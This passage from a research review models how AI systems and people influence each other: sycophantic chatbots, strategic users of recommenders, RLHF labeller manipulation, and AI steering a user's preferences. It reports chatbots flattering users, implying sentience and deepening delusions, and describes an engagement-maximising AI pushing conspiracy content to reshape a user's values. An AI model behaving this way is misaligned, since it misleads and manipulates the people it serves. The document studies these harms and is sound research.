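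To test this, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. Most people guess something like "increases by two", but the rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how confident they were, and saw a new sequence. When the sequences were random examples of the rule, 29.5 per cent of participants discovered it, compared with 8.4 per cent when the chatbot picked sequences that fitted their guess and 5.9 per cent when the chatbot was GPT-5.1 in its default state. The default chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as chatbots told to be sycophantic.

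Sequences chosen to contradict people's guesses helped less than random ones. Of the people who saw them, 14.1 per cent discovered the rule, and the advantage over confirming sequences was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing people examples that don't depend on their guesses than for arguing with them. More people dropped out before the last confidence rating when the sequences were random (16 per cent) than when they were confirming (2 per cent), which makes the comparison of confidence less reliable.

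### A sycophantic chatbot and a Bayesian user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether users would be safe if they knew about sycophancy. In one of their examples, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe ($H=1$, which is the truth) or dangerous ($H=0$). Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to their current beliefs.
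2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability $\sigma$, it chooses the report that will do most to support the user's stated opinion. Otherwise, it reports one of the two pieces truthfully and at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

A "hallucinating" sycophant can make up evidence, while a "factual" one can only choose between two true pieces of evidence. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of $\sigma$, from 0 to 1. Each user began 50 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, and the researchers counted how many ever became 99 per cent sure.

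A naive user in this model thinks that $\sigma$ is zero. Each report multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so becoming 99 per cent sure of the view against vaccines takes 12 more reports against them than for them. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is below $(2/3)^{12}$, or 0.8 per cent. With a hallucinating sycophant, the chance rises with $\sigma$ and reaches 50 per cent when $\sigma$ is 1, because the user is then equally likely to become certain of either view. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's view, also misled naive users, but significantly less often.

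Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate of false certainty, but even at $\sigma = 0.1$ the rate stayed significantly above that of an impartial chatbot. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a factual chatbot with $\sigma = 1$ can find a true piece of evidence for this 64 per cent of the time. When the user says that they are safe, it reports evidence against vaccines only if both pieces of evidence point that way, which happens 16 per cent of the time. If the user's belief that vaccines are dangerous is $p$, the chance of a report against them is therefore $0.16 + 0.48p$. This is more than one half when $p$ is above about 0.71, so above that level true statements push the user further from the truth on average.

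An informed user knows how the chatbot works except for the value of $\sigma$. They start by treating every value as equally likely, and learn about $\sigma$ and vaccines together. This requires them to reason about a chatbot that reasons about a naive user who trusts an impartial chatbot. Informed users were much less likely than naive users to become falsely certain. With a hallucinating sycophant, their rate of false certainty was still significantly above the impartial baseline for $\sigma$ between 0.1 and 0.5, but it fell once $\sigma$ reached 0.6, because constant agreement is easy to detect. With a factual sycophant, the rate kept rising with $\sigma$ and was significantly above the baseline from 0.2 upwards. The factual chatbot was therefore more dangerous for informed users, probably because selected truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy.

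### A ceiling on false certainty

The following calculation is not from Chandra and colleagues' paper, but it uses their assumptions to limit how often an informed user can be falsely certain. Let $L_t$ be the user's odds for $H=0$ against $H=1$ after $t$ rounds. These start at 1, and each report $r$ multiplies them by how likely it was under $H=0$ relative to $H=1$. Suppose that $H=1$ is true and that $\sigma$ really is drawn from the user's prior. Then, given everything said so far,

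$$E[L_{t+1}] = L_t \sum_r P(r \mid H{=}1)\, \frac{P(r \mid H{=}0)}{P(r \mid H{=}1)} = L_t \sum_r P(r \mid H{=}0) = L_t.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching $99. Being 99 per cent sure that $H=0$ means having odds of 99, so an informed user becomes this sure of the falsehood in at most 1 in 99 conversations, however long they last.

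This is an average over all values of $\sigma$, so the rate can be higher at some of them. It could be as high as 10 per cent across a tenth of the range if it were close to zero everywhere else. But at least half of the values must have a rate of no more than about 2 per cent.

The simulations fit this pattern. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the increases for informed users as small. With 10,000 conversations per value, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point is detectable, so an increase can be statistically significant and still be well below the ceiling. The ceiling doesn't apply to naive users, whose rate reaches 50 per cent, because they are wrong about how the chatbot produces its reports.

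"Ideal Bayesian" therefore covers two different kinds of user. The naive user updates perfectly but has a false model of the chatbot, so they are not fully rational in the sense of the argument. The informed user has a correct model, and when they are 99 per cent certain, they should expect to be wrong at most 1 per cent of the time. On average, they would still make at least as good decisions with the chatbot as without it. Chandra and colleagues show that a sycophantic chatbot can nonetheless cause more false certainty in the informed user than an impartial one, much as the prosecutor wins more convictions even when the judge knows the prosecutor's tactics.

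The informed user's protection also depends on their prior, which treats all values of $\sigma$ as equally likely. But Chandra and colleagues cite a study that found rates of 50 to 70 per cent across several leading models. If most real chatbots fall within a narrow range like this, the user's prior is not calibrated, and the ceiling of 1 in 99 no longer holds for the chatbots they meet. Among a billion users, even rates far below 1 per cent would affect a great many people.

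### Humans who make mistakes

A common way to model imperfect choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with its expected payoff:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta E[u(a)]}.$$

A person with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a very high $\beta$ almost always chooses the best option. Mistakes are most common when the options are almost equally good.

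For such a person, information can have negative value. In another example by Emmons and colleagues, a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better setting, and the full manual also gives its value. With $\beta = 1$, a user who has read only the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 and chooses it 98 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93. A user who has read the manual almost always chooses the better setting when it is worth 7, but chooses the worse one 27 per cent of the time when the better one is worth 1. Their average payoff is 3.86, so a helpful assistant would hide the manual.

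Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user who chooses among five products, each with one quality that only the user can see and one that the assistant may be able to see. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect choosing for the user. As the user became more accurate, hiding products did more harm, because it also kept the user from using what they knew about those products. When the assistant had no private information, it had no reason to hide anything.

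The Boltzmann formula also implies that an AI can steer people by repeating an option. If two products are equally good, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If a shop lists ten copies of one, that product's chance rises to ten in eleven. Real people would probably not treat ten copies as ten separate options, so this effect may be an artefact of the formula. More importantly, a Boltzmann human's mistakes are random, whereas real mistakes often follow a pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90 per cent survival rate" than one with a "10 per cent fatality rate". The two phrases contain the same information, so neither a Bayesian nor a Boltzmann human would respond to the difference.

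Other models assume that people update their beliefs in a biased way. For example, a user might give full weight to evidence that supports their current view and half weight to evidence against it. In Chandra and colleagues' setting, an impartial chatbot gives someone who thinks vaccines are dangerous supporting evidence 40 per cent of the time and opposing evidence 60 per cent of the time. After weighting, these count for 0.4 and 0.3, so the user drifts further from the truth even though the chatbot is honest. When people update this way, a decline in the accuracy of their beliefs is not good evidence that an AI has manipulated them, so an auditor would need to compare the AI with an honest alternative.

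### Overridden or rational?

Models of imperfect humans can represent an AI making someone act against their own preferences, but an observer can't establish that this has happened from the person's behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function $R$, which is what they want, and a planner $p$, which turns what they want into a policy. The observer sees only the policy $p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise and plan well, or hate exercise and plan as badly as possible.

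Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. If a planner $p$ with reward function $R$ explains what a person does, so does a planner that does the opposite, paired with $-R$, and this explanation is about as simple. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that no amount of behavioural data can supply these assumptions.

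They apply this to an AI that can override a person's policy, for example with manipulative advertising or, in the extreme, brain surgery. Afterwards, the person acts as though maximising a new reward function. If Bob now clicks on every conspiracy theory, he may be perfectly rational and want to do so, or he may want what he always wanted but be less able to pursue it because of what the AI did. Both explanations predict the same clicks. An analyst who assumes full rationality will always choose the first, and so can never discover that an AI has overridden anyone.

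Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides a person's reward function $R$ when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour scores far below the best possible under $R$. They acknowledge that, because there is no natural baseline, an AI that merely fails to make an irrational person rational also counts as overriding them.

They also show that an AI trying to serve people may have a reason to override them. If a person plans badly, making them pursue $R$ perfectly raises their score. Even if they plan well, the AI may gain by giving them goals that are easier to satisfy. Suppose a person left alone scores 50 out of 100 by their original preferences, which is the best anyone could do. After an override, they would score 49.8 by those preferences and 100 by the new ones. If the AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the new preferences are the ones that count, the override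 has an expected score of $0.99 \times 49.8 + 0.01 \times 100 = 50.3$, so the AI prefers it.

### Evidence from conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, which a language model labelled using 28 categories. Its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement about 78 per cent of the time in a sample of 560. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5 per cent attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages.

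This resembles the loop in Chandra and colleagues' model, but it can't be inferred from the logs that sycophancy caused the delusions. The participants came forward because they had suffered harm, and the study had no comparison group of users who hadn't. Four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o, now an old model.

The logs also contain forms of influence that the model leaves out. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations talks only about the outside world, while the real chatbots also made claims about themselves. About a fifth of their messages implied that they were sentient, and such claims appeared in 18 of the 19 logs. Knowing what kind of system they are dealing with protects informed users, but these messages undermine that knowledge.

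Suspicion did not always help, either. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusions kept growing even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were just agreeing with them. In other research they cite, some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others thought it acceptable or even liked it. Someone who enjoys agreement for its own sake isn't making a mistake about the evidence, and telling them about sycophancy gives them no reason to stop.

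Affection may have mattered as much as agreement. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. After either of them expressed it, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. People may say such things in conversations that were going to be long anyway. But if the chatbot's expressions of interest made users want to stay, a model in which people only update their beliefs would miss the effect, because those expressions gave no evidence about vaccines, physics or anything else the users were discussing.

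## Humans who anticipate influence and shape the AI in return

People who know that a system learns from them can try to control what it learns. User strategization means choosing clicks, ratings or answers for their effect on what the system will do later. Cen and colleagues, who ran the music-player experiment described in the first section, define it by comparison with a naive user. Let $U(Z,B)$ be the user's payoff from responding to a recommendation $Z$ with behaviour $B$. The two kinds of user then follow the policies

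$$\pi^{naive}(Z) = \arg\max_B U(Z,B), \qquad \pi^{strat} = \arg\max_{\pi} E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t,B_t)\right].$$

A strategic user expects their behaviour to affect later recommendations, and predicts how based on a belief about the platform's algorithm, which may be wrong. Both this belief and $T$, the number of steps the user plans for, can affect a strategic user's behaviour, but neither affects a naive user's.

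### Testing whether people do this

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people for their experiment and analysed data from 657. Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so nothing people did affected what they heard. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, one group read a message about likes, another read one about listening time, and a third read nothing about how the algorithm worked.

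Compared with this last group, people who had read about likes rated 2.9 more songs on average, and those who had read about listening time rated 3.0 fewer. Because the message about listening time didn't mention ratings, the drop suggests that people normally assume ratings count, and put less effort into rating when something else seems to matter more. Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls.

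Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but this can't easily explain the extra clicks on controls that nobody had mentioned. Another result fits the strategic explanation less well. People who expected recommendations had more reason to care how the algorithm worked, yet the messages about it did not clearly affect them more than they affected other participants. The experiment also doesn't show whether strategizing got anyone better music.

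The survey finding that nearly half of participants strategize on real platforms is less certain. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47 per cent as strategic, 28 per cent as not strategic and the rest as unclear, but the first figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed TikTok users in *Recommending to Strategic Users* and found that nearly 60 per cent deliberately curated their feeds. One respondent watched even dull videos to the end if they were in the "correct" categories, and skipped videos in the "wrong" categories. Both surveys recruited participants through online platforms for paid tasks, whose users may be unusually aware of algorithms.

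*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposite view, that most users will choose whatever they like best at the time. Both views may be partly right, since people can use simple tricks without working out an equilibrium. They also seem to make more effort when they have more to gain. Expecting recommendations led frequent users of music services such as Spotify to rate 4.7 more songs and infrequent users to rate 1.5 more.

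### Skipping a song you like

Haupt and colleagues model a platform that learns about users who know it is learning. The platform commits in advance to a rule for turning early behaviour into later recommendations. In the first stage, the "cold start", it shows new users a variety of content and records what they consume. In the second stage, it applies the rule. Users care about both stages, and the platform's objective is their enjoyment, so their interests don't conflict. But the platform treats their early behaviour as a sincere expression of their preferences.

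An example with invented numbers shows why users might still hide what they like. Of every 100 new users of a music service, 60 are rock fans and 40 are folk fans, and all of them like the current chart hit. During the trial, the service offers everyone the hit. It also offers a rock song to a random three-quarters of users and a folk song to a random half. Afterwards, each user gets ten songs of whichever genre the service predicts they prefer. A song is worth 1 to someone who likes it and 0 to anyone else.

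Suppose the folk fans all skip the hit. The service then takes anyone who plays only the hit for a rock fan, and anyone who plays nothing for a folk fan. A folk fan who plays the hit gains 1. But half the time they have no folk song to play, so they end up with ten rock songs, for an average loss of 5. Skipping the hit is therefore the best response. The table shows a folk fan's average payoff:

| | This folk fan plays the hit | This folk fan skips it |
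|---|---|---|
| **Other folk fans all skip it** | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| **Other folk fans all play it** | 11.5 | 10.5 |

The payoffs in the second row are higher or equal because the other folk fans' choices affect what the service can infer from a user playing the hit. If they all play it, the users who play only the hit include 15 rock fans and 20 folk fans, so the service gives this group folk songs. Haupt and colleagues prove a similar result for populations with two types of user. When a group distorts its behaviour, the platform overestimates how extreme the group's tastes are, so each member would do at least as well if the others stopped.

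Users who don't strategize can lose the most. A folk fan who plays the hit without strategizing averages 6.5 when the others skip it, but would average 11.5 if they played it too. In Haupt and colleagues' main example, the majority behaves naturally, while minority users avoid mainstream content they like and act more stereotypical than they are.

The researchers suggest several remedies, including a promise to ignore what people do with universally popular content. In the example, this would let folk fans enjoy the hit, but the service would give folk songs to the 15 rock fans who had no rock song to play. Another is to change the cold start. If the service offered everyone one rock song and one folk song, it could identify every user, and nobody would have a reason to skip the hit.

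### When users act together

A folk fan who understood all this still couldn't fix it alone. If $n$ of the 40 folk fans play the hit, about $n/2$ will have nothing else to play. They outnumber the 15 rock fans in the same position only if $n$ is more than 30. If $n$ is 30 or less, each folk fan who plays the hit loses 4 on average. At least 31 would have to change together, and the service would have to detect the change.

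Once enough folk fans had changed their behavior, the new arrangement would hold without further effort, since any fan who went back to skipping the hit would lose 1 unit of payoff. The drivers who logged off together to raise fares had a harder task, because each could earn more by breaking the agreement. Online campaigns may therefore last longer when they only need to change what a signal means than when members must keep making sacrifices.

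A group's success can also harm others. The folk fans would gain 40 in total, but the 15 misclassified rock fans would lose 150. Those rock fans would then have a reason to look for their own signal.

### Strategic feedback when training language models

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a way of aggregating preferences. Labellers therefore resemble voters, who sometimes have reasons to vote tactically.

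Suppose three labellers want a model's caution to be 2, 3 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the developer uses the average, honest reports give 4, but the third labeller can raise the result to 5 by reporting 10. If the developer uses the median, the result is 3 and exaggeration has no effect. A training method is strategy-proof if no labeller can ever gain by misreporting. The median is strategy-proof here, but if each person's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, the total loss is higher at the median (17) than at the honest average (14).

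Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing RLHF methods are open to manipulation, and that in the worst case a single labeller can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. The labeller in their example does this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

They then prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategy-proof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average payoff in the worst case. For example, a developer could draw one of ten labellers at random and train the model to suit that person, which would give nobody a reason to lie. Suppose each labeller has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. The random draw gives an average payoff of 0.1, about a tenth of what the compromise would give.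 The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that few voting rules are immune to tactical voting when there are three or more options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that a model's average features can be adjusted independently of each other. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. Labellers can still gain a little by lying, but the upper bound on this gain halves when each labeller makes four times as many comparisons. With enough labellers and comparisons, the model approaches the best one for the group.

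In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe what all strategy-proof methods have in common. In their model, person $n$ has a preference parameter $\theta_n$, which gives a weight to each feature of an answer. A single vector $\psi$ summarises the effects of a deployed model, and person $n$'s welfare is $\theta_n \cdot \psi$. A method is strategy-proof exactly when it chooses, for each person, the value of $\psi$ that the person likes best from a menu. Other people's reports determine what is on that menu, so the person can't add to it by lying.

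One such method holds a separate vote on each question the model will face, with two possible answers each time. It ignores how strongly people prefer an answer, so they have no reason to exaggerate, but the majority can choose an answer that leaves the group worse off overall. If six people would gain 1 from an answer and four would lose 5, that answer wins and the group loses 14 in total.

Developers can avoid some of this trade-off when they can check the answers later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation service that fine-tunes a language model on drivers' traffic reports, which drivers may exaggerate to gain influence. The service later compares the reports with data from road sensors and gives more weight to drivers who were accurate. Hao and Duan prove that drivers then do best by reporting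 honestly. The service's total loss, compared with relying on the most accurate driver from the start, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Under the median rule, it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if everyone is honest, because the median never gives full weight to the most accurate driver.

This solution suits questions of fact, but a developer cannot measure whether a labeller really prefers the more cautious of two answers, and so has nothing to compare the labeller's report with.

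### What it costs to pretend

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that pays people to make sustainable choices. The regulator infers each person's profile from past choices and offers more to those who seem to need more persuading. People can mislead it only by changing what they actually do, so a keen cyclist who pretends to prefer driving has to cycle less. The paper uses this drawback to limit how much a person can gain from misleading the regulator.

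The average advantage of pretending in round $t$ is the gain from better offers minus the cost of making choices that the person doesn't like. Araldo and colleagues prove that

$$\text{gain}_t \le R\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)D}.$$

Here $R$ is how much more the pretender would get, on average, from the best offer than from the worst. $D$ measures how easily a single choice distinguishes the fake profile from the real one. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the cost is higher than this bound, pretending can't leave the pretender better off in that round.

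Suppose a ride is worth £1 more to the cyclist than a drive, and the regulator offers either nothing or £1 per ride. The cyclist would naturally ride on 60 per cent of days without the payment and 70 per cent with it, while the person they imitate would ride on 30 and 40 per cent of days. Pretending costs at least 30p a day, $R$ is 50p and $D$ is about 0.19. On the fourth day, the gain is at most 27p, so pretending isn't worthwhile. On the fifth day, the upper bound on the gain is 31p, so we can no longer rule out that pretending is worthwhile.

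If the regulator believed what people wrote on a form, the cyclist could claim to prefer driving, keep cycling, and immediately gain 80p a day. Araldo and colleagues argue that earlier research was too pessimistic about manipulation because it assumed the regulator would believe such claims. In their simulation, based on travel choices in London, when the regulator learned from behaviour instead, people lost more by pretending than they gained.

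In the cyclist's case, the bound still only implies a delay. Once the regulator is convinced, the pretender averages 80p a day, compared with 60p for an honest cyclist who gets no payment, so a patient person could profit. The model also assumes that people keep up one fake profile in every round. A cyclist who went back to their usual habits after getting the higher payment would do even better, at least until the regulator noticed.

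Araldo and colleagues also find that the bound is tighter when profiles are harder to tell apart, so an inaccurate regulator may deter manipulation better. But similar profiles are cheaper to imitate. If the cyclist imitated someone who rides on 50 per cent of days without the payment and 60 per cent with it, the imitation would cost as little as 10p a day, and the bound would rule it out for only two days.

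### When to check and when to delegate

Users also shape what happens next by deciding how carefully to check an AI's work. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models people who change strategies with experience. Someone who finds enough of an AI's answers satisfactory keeps relying on it, while repeated errors may lead them to change how they use it. Hila finds that when a whole population behaves this way, sensible individual choices can create a prisoner's dilemma.

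Suppose 5 per cent of an AI's answers are wrong, and a user can catch any error by spending two minutes checking the answer. If an error isn't caught, the user loses 20 minutes and their colleagues lose 100 minutes in total, because it ends up in documents they rely on. Checking saves the user only one minute on average, less than it takes, so they accept answers without checking. If everyone does this, the group loses six minutes per answer on average, compared with two if everyone checks.

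Hila argues that delegation can become locked in, with shared standards of evidence declining as more people stop checking. Communication and institutional rules can prevent this by committing people to checking. In the example, an employer could require a check before an answer enters a shared document.

Delegation also affects what developers learn from feedback. When a user approves an answer without checking it, the approval is evidence that the answer looked right, which doesn't mean it was right. If a developer trains on such approvals, the model may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Users who have become less used to checking answers will then have more reason to check them.

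### What the AI learns from strategic users

A user's strategizing can also benefit the platform, as it did when the horror fan skipped every comedy. Cen and colleagues prove that if the user and the platform have the same payoffs and the platform's algorithm stays the same, the platform does at least as well with a strategic user as with a naive one.

The data can mislead the platform when it uses them for another purpose. Suppose it considers showing fewer violent films. In its records, the horror fan never clicks on comedies, so it predicts that clicks will fall. But under the new algorithm, the user might do better by clicking on the comedies they like and ignoring horror, and clicks could rise. Cen and colleagues prove that such predictions can be badly wrong even when the new algorithm is very similar to the old one and the platform's models can describe almost any pattern of clicks.

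Inferring the preference parameter $\theta$ from behaviour is just as risky. In the music service's records, no folk fan plays the hit, although all of them like it. One participant in the music-player study disliked a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. An AI that treats these actions as honest choices will get the sign of the preference wrong. It may then act on the error, for example by removing chart hits from folk fans' feeds, and so lose any chance of discovering it.

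A platform could look for signals that users don't think to manipulate, such as how fast they scroll. Cen and colleagues warn that once users find out, they will manage their scrolling too and trust the platform less. They suggest making strategizing unnecessary instead. They call an algorithm $\kappa$-trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to strategize and guarantees them an average payoff of at least $\kappa$. The second condition matters because an algorithm that ignored its users would meet the first.

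One proposal is to let users choose between several algorithms. Some people already do this by keeping separate accounts for different moods. With separate feeds for horror and comedy, a horror fan could click on a good comedy without filling the horror feed with bad comedies.

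## Games in which the human's preferences change during play

The people in the cursor experiments and the persuasion games could choose what to do, but their preferences stayed fixed. If preferences can change during a game, as in the DR-MDP, the modeller must decide which preferences guide a person's plans for a time when they will want something else.

### Adding θ to a stochastic game

Two players who act repeatedly in a changing environment are usually modelled with a stochastic game. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) defines this as a tuple $\langle S, A^1, A^2, r^1, r^2, p, \gamma \rangle$. It contains the states, each player's actions, each player's payoff function, transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions, and a factor $\gamma$ that discounts later payoffs. The payoff functions never change. To let the human's payoff function change, we can add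 the preference parameter $\theta$ to the transitions, as in the DR-MDP:

$$G = \langle S, \Theta, A^H, A^A, T, R^H_\theta, R^A, \gamma \rangle, \qquad T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a^H, a^A).$$

The human's own actions now help determine their later preferences. This seems realistic. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

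A person at step $t$ can judge a later step $k$ by their present preferences, $\theta_t$, or by the ones they will have then, $\theta_k$. Let $\lambda$ be the weight they put on their present preferences, and let $R^H_\theta(k)$ be the payoff at step $k$ as judged by $\theta$. The person then maximises

$$V_t = E\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} \left(\lambda R^H_{\theta_t}(k) + (1-\lambda) R^H_{\theta_k}(k)\right)\right].$$

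If $\lambda$ is zero, the person cares only about how satisfied they will be at each moment. Then $\theta$ is another part of the state, and $G$ is an ordinary stochastic game. If $\lambda$ is greater than zero, the person's objective changes whenever $\theta$ does, so they may later abandon a plan that looks best today.

The game still has an equilibrium if we treat each value of $\theta$ as a separate player, who moves whenever the person has that $\theta$. Each of these players has a fixed payoff function. A person with two possible values of $\theta$ and one AI therefore make a three-player game. Fink and Takahashi separately proved in 1964 that discounted stochastic games with finitely many players, states and actions have equilibria.

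The AI's payoff function, $R^A$, is a separate choice, and so is the $\theta$ an outside observer uses to judge the result. Carroll and colleagues also suggest extending the model so that payoffs can depend directly on the change from one $\theta$ to another. Someone could then object to an AI changing their preferences even if they had nothing against the new ones.

### Bob gets the choice to leave

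This example extends the story of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Bob can use a service for five periods or leave at the start. Leaving is worth 0 to both him and the AI. Ordinary use is worth 10 per period by his original values, and the other payoffs are the same as before. The AI maximises real-time reward, and there is no discounting.

| | AI's real-time reward | Judged by Bob's original values | Judged by his influenced values |
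|---|---|---|---|
| Passive Bob | 300 | −500 | 500 |
| Bob foresees the influence and leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI commits not to influence Bob, who stays | 50 | 50 | −500 |

If Bob is passive, he has no choice but to stay, and the AI exposes him to conspiracy theories in every period. If he can choose and judges everything by his original values, he expects this and leaves. Both he and the AI would be better off if the AI could commit to not influencing his preferences. In the one-player model, being free to influence Bob raises the AI's payoff by 250, from 50 to 300. In the game, it lowers the AI's payoff by 50.

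This prediction depends on $\lambda$. If Bob gives some weight to his future preferences, the first exposure is worth −100 and each of the other four is worth $100 - 200\lambda$. Staying is worth $300 - 800\lambda$ in total, so he leaves only if $\lambda$ is above 3/8. Two people who have the same original values and foresee the same future can therefore make opposite choices if their $\lambda$ differs.

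Bob could not protect himself as well by waiting to leave until he saw a conspiracy theory, because one exposure makes him want to see more, and he would then not carry out his threat to leave. In an ordinary game, a threat may fail because carrying it out would leave the player worse off, but here it fails because the AI removes Bob's wish to carry it out.

A short relationship protects Bob better. Over only two periods, exposing Bob doesn't benefit the AI, so it has no reason to influence him even without a promise. This remedy doesn't always work. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement immediately but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. An AI that plans only one step ahead will use clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it.

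### Trust and reputation

Suppose Bob thinks there is a probability $p$ that the AI is committed to leaving him alone. Staying is worth $50p - 500(1-p)$ to him, so he gains from staying only if $p$ is greater than 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

A trustworthy AI can't reassure Bob just by spending money, for instance on an advertising campaign. It would gain 50 from his trust, while an AI that planned to influence him would gain 300 and could afford to spend more. A penalty for influencing Bob would work if it were larger than 250, because the AI would then gain less than the 50 it could get without influencing him. But somebody other than Bob would have to enforce the penalty, since Bob wouldn't object once he had been influenced.

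The AI might also commit itself by changing its own preferences. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that an AI agent could adopt new preferences because its later self would then better achieve its present goals. If Bob's AI switched to judging every period by his original values, and Bob could verify this, he would stay, and the AI would get 50 by its old objective instead of 0.

If a company serves one user after another, and each can see how it treated the previous ones, there can be several equilibria. In one, nobody joins, and the company would influence anyone who did. In another, everyone joins unless the company has influenced someone before, in which case nobody ever joins again. The company then chooses between a payoff of 50 from every user and a payoff of 300 from a single one. If its payoff from each user counts $\delta$ times as much as its payoff from the previous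 user, influencing nobody is worth $50/(1-\delta)$, which is at least 300 when $\delta$ is 5/6 or more.

The payoffs and abilities of the company and its users are the same in both equilibria, and only their expectations differ. The better equilibrium also requires new users to recognise when others have been influenced. Reviews may not help them do this, because users who have become conspiracy theorists will recommend the service.

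### What counts as influence when both players adapt

If the human is passive, each AI policy produces one probability distribution over sequences of $\theta$. An analyst can compare this distribution with the one produced by Carroll and colleagues' inaction policy. In a game, the distribution also depends on the human's policy, so the analyst has to decide what the human would do if the AI were inactive.

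Suppose that reading everything with suspicion can turn someone into a cynic. The table gives the (invented) chance that Bob becomes one within a year:

| | AI is inactive | AI steers |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob is open** | 10% | 70% |
| **Bob is guarded** | 40% | 50% |

The AI steers Bob, who is guarded because he expects it to, and he has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a cynic. If someone secretly switched off the steering, Bob would stay guarded and the chance would fall to 40 per cent. If they told him first, he would relax and it would fall to 10 per cent. The AI's influence is therefore 10 percentage points by the first comparison and 40 by the second. The first corresponds to what Hammond and colleagues call a post-policy intervention, and the second to a pre-policy intervention.

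*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method to interventions that only some of the players can see. For example, a company might stop steering its users, and only those who read a certain newspaper might learn of it. The paper also evaluates claims across a set of equilibria. If the announcement could lead to an equilibrium with open users or to one with guarded users, an auditor could say only that the influence was at least 10 points.

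When Bob leaves the service at the start, his $\theta$ stays the same, but he loses the 50 he would have gained from an AI he could trust.

Responsibility for a change is also harder to assign, because each party's share depends on the order in which we introduce their behaviour. The chance of cynicism is 10 per cent when Bob is open and the AI is inactive, and 50 per cent when Bob is guarded and the AI steers him, a rise of 40 points. If we introduce the steering first, it adds 60 points and Bob's guardedness then takes away 20, so his guardedness appears to have protected him. If we introduce the guardedness first, it adds 30 points and the steering adds only 10, so his guardedness appears to have harmed him.

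Averaging the two would attribute 35 points to the AI and 5 to Bob, but nothing in the game requires this. It may be fairer to attribute all 40 to the AI if Bob was guarded only because the AI steered. That argument is weaker if he was reacting to an unfounded rumour and would have been just as guarded with an inactive AI. Assigning responsibility therefore requires knowing why each player chose their policy, which the probabilities in the table don't show.

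### Earlier and later selves as players

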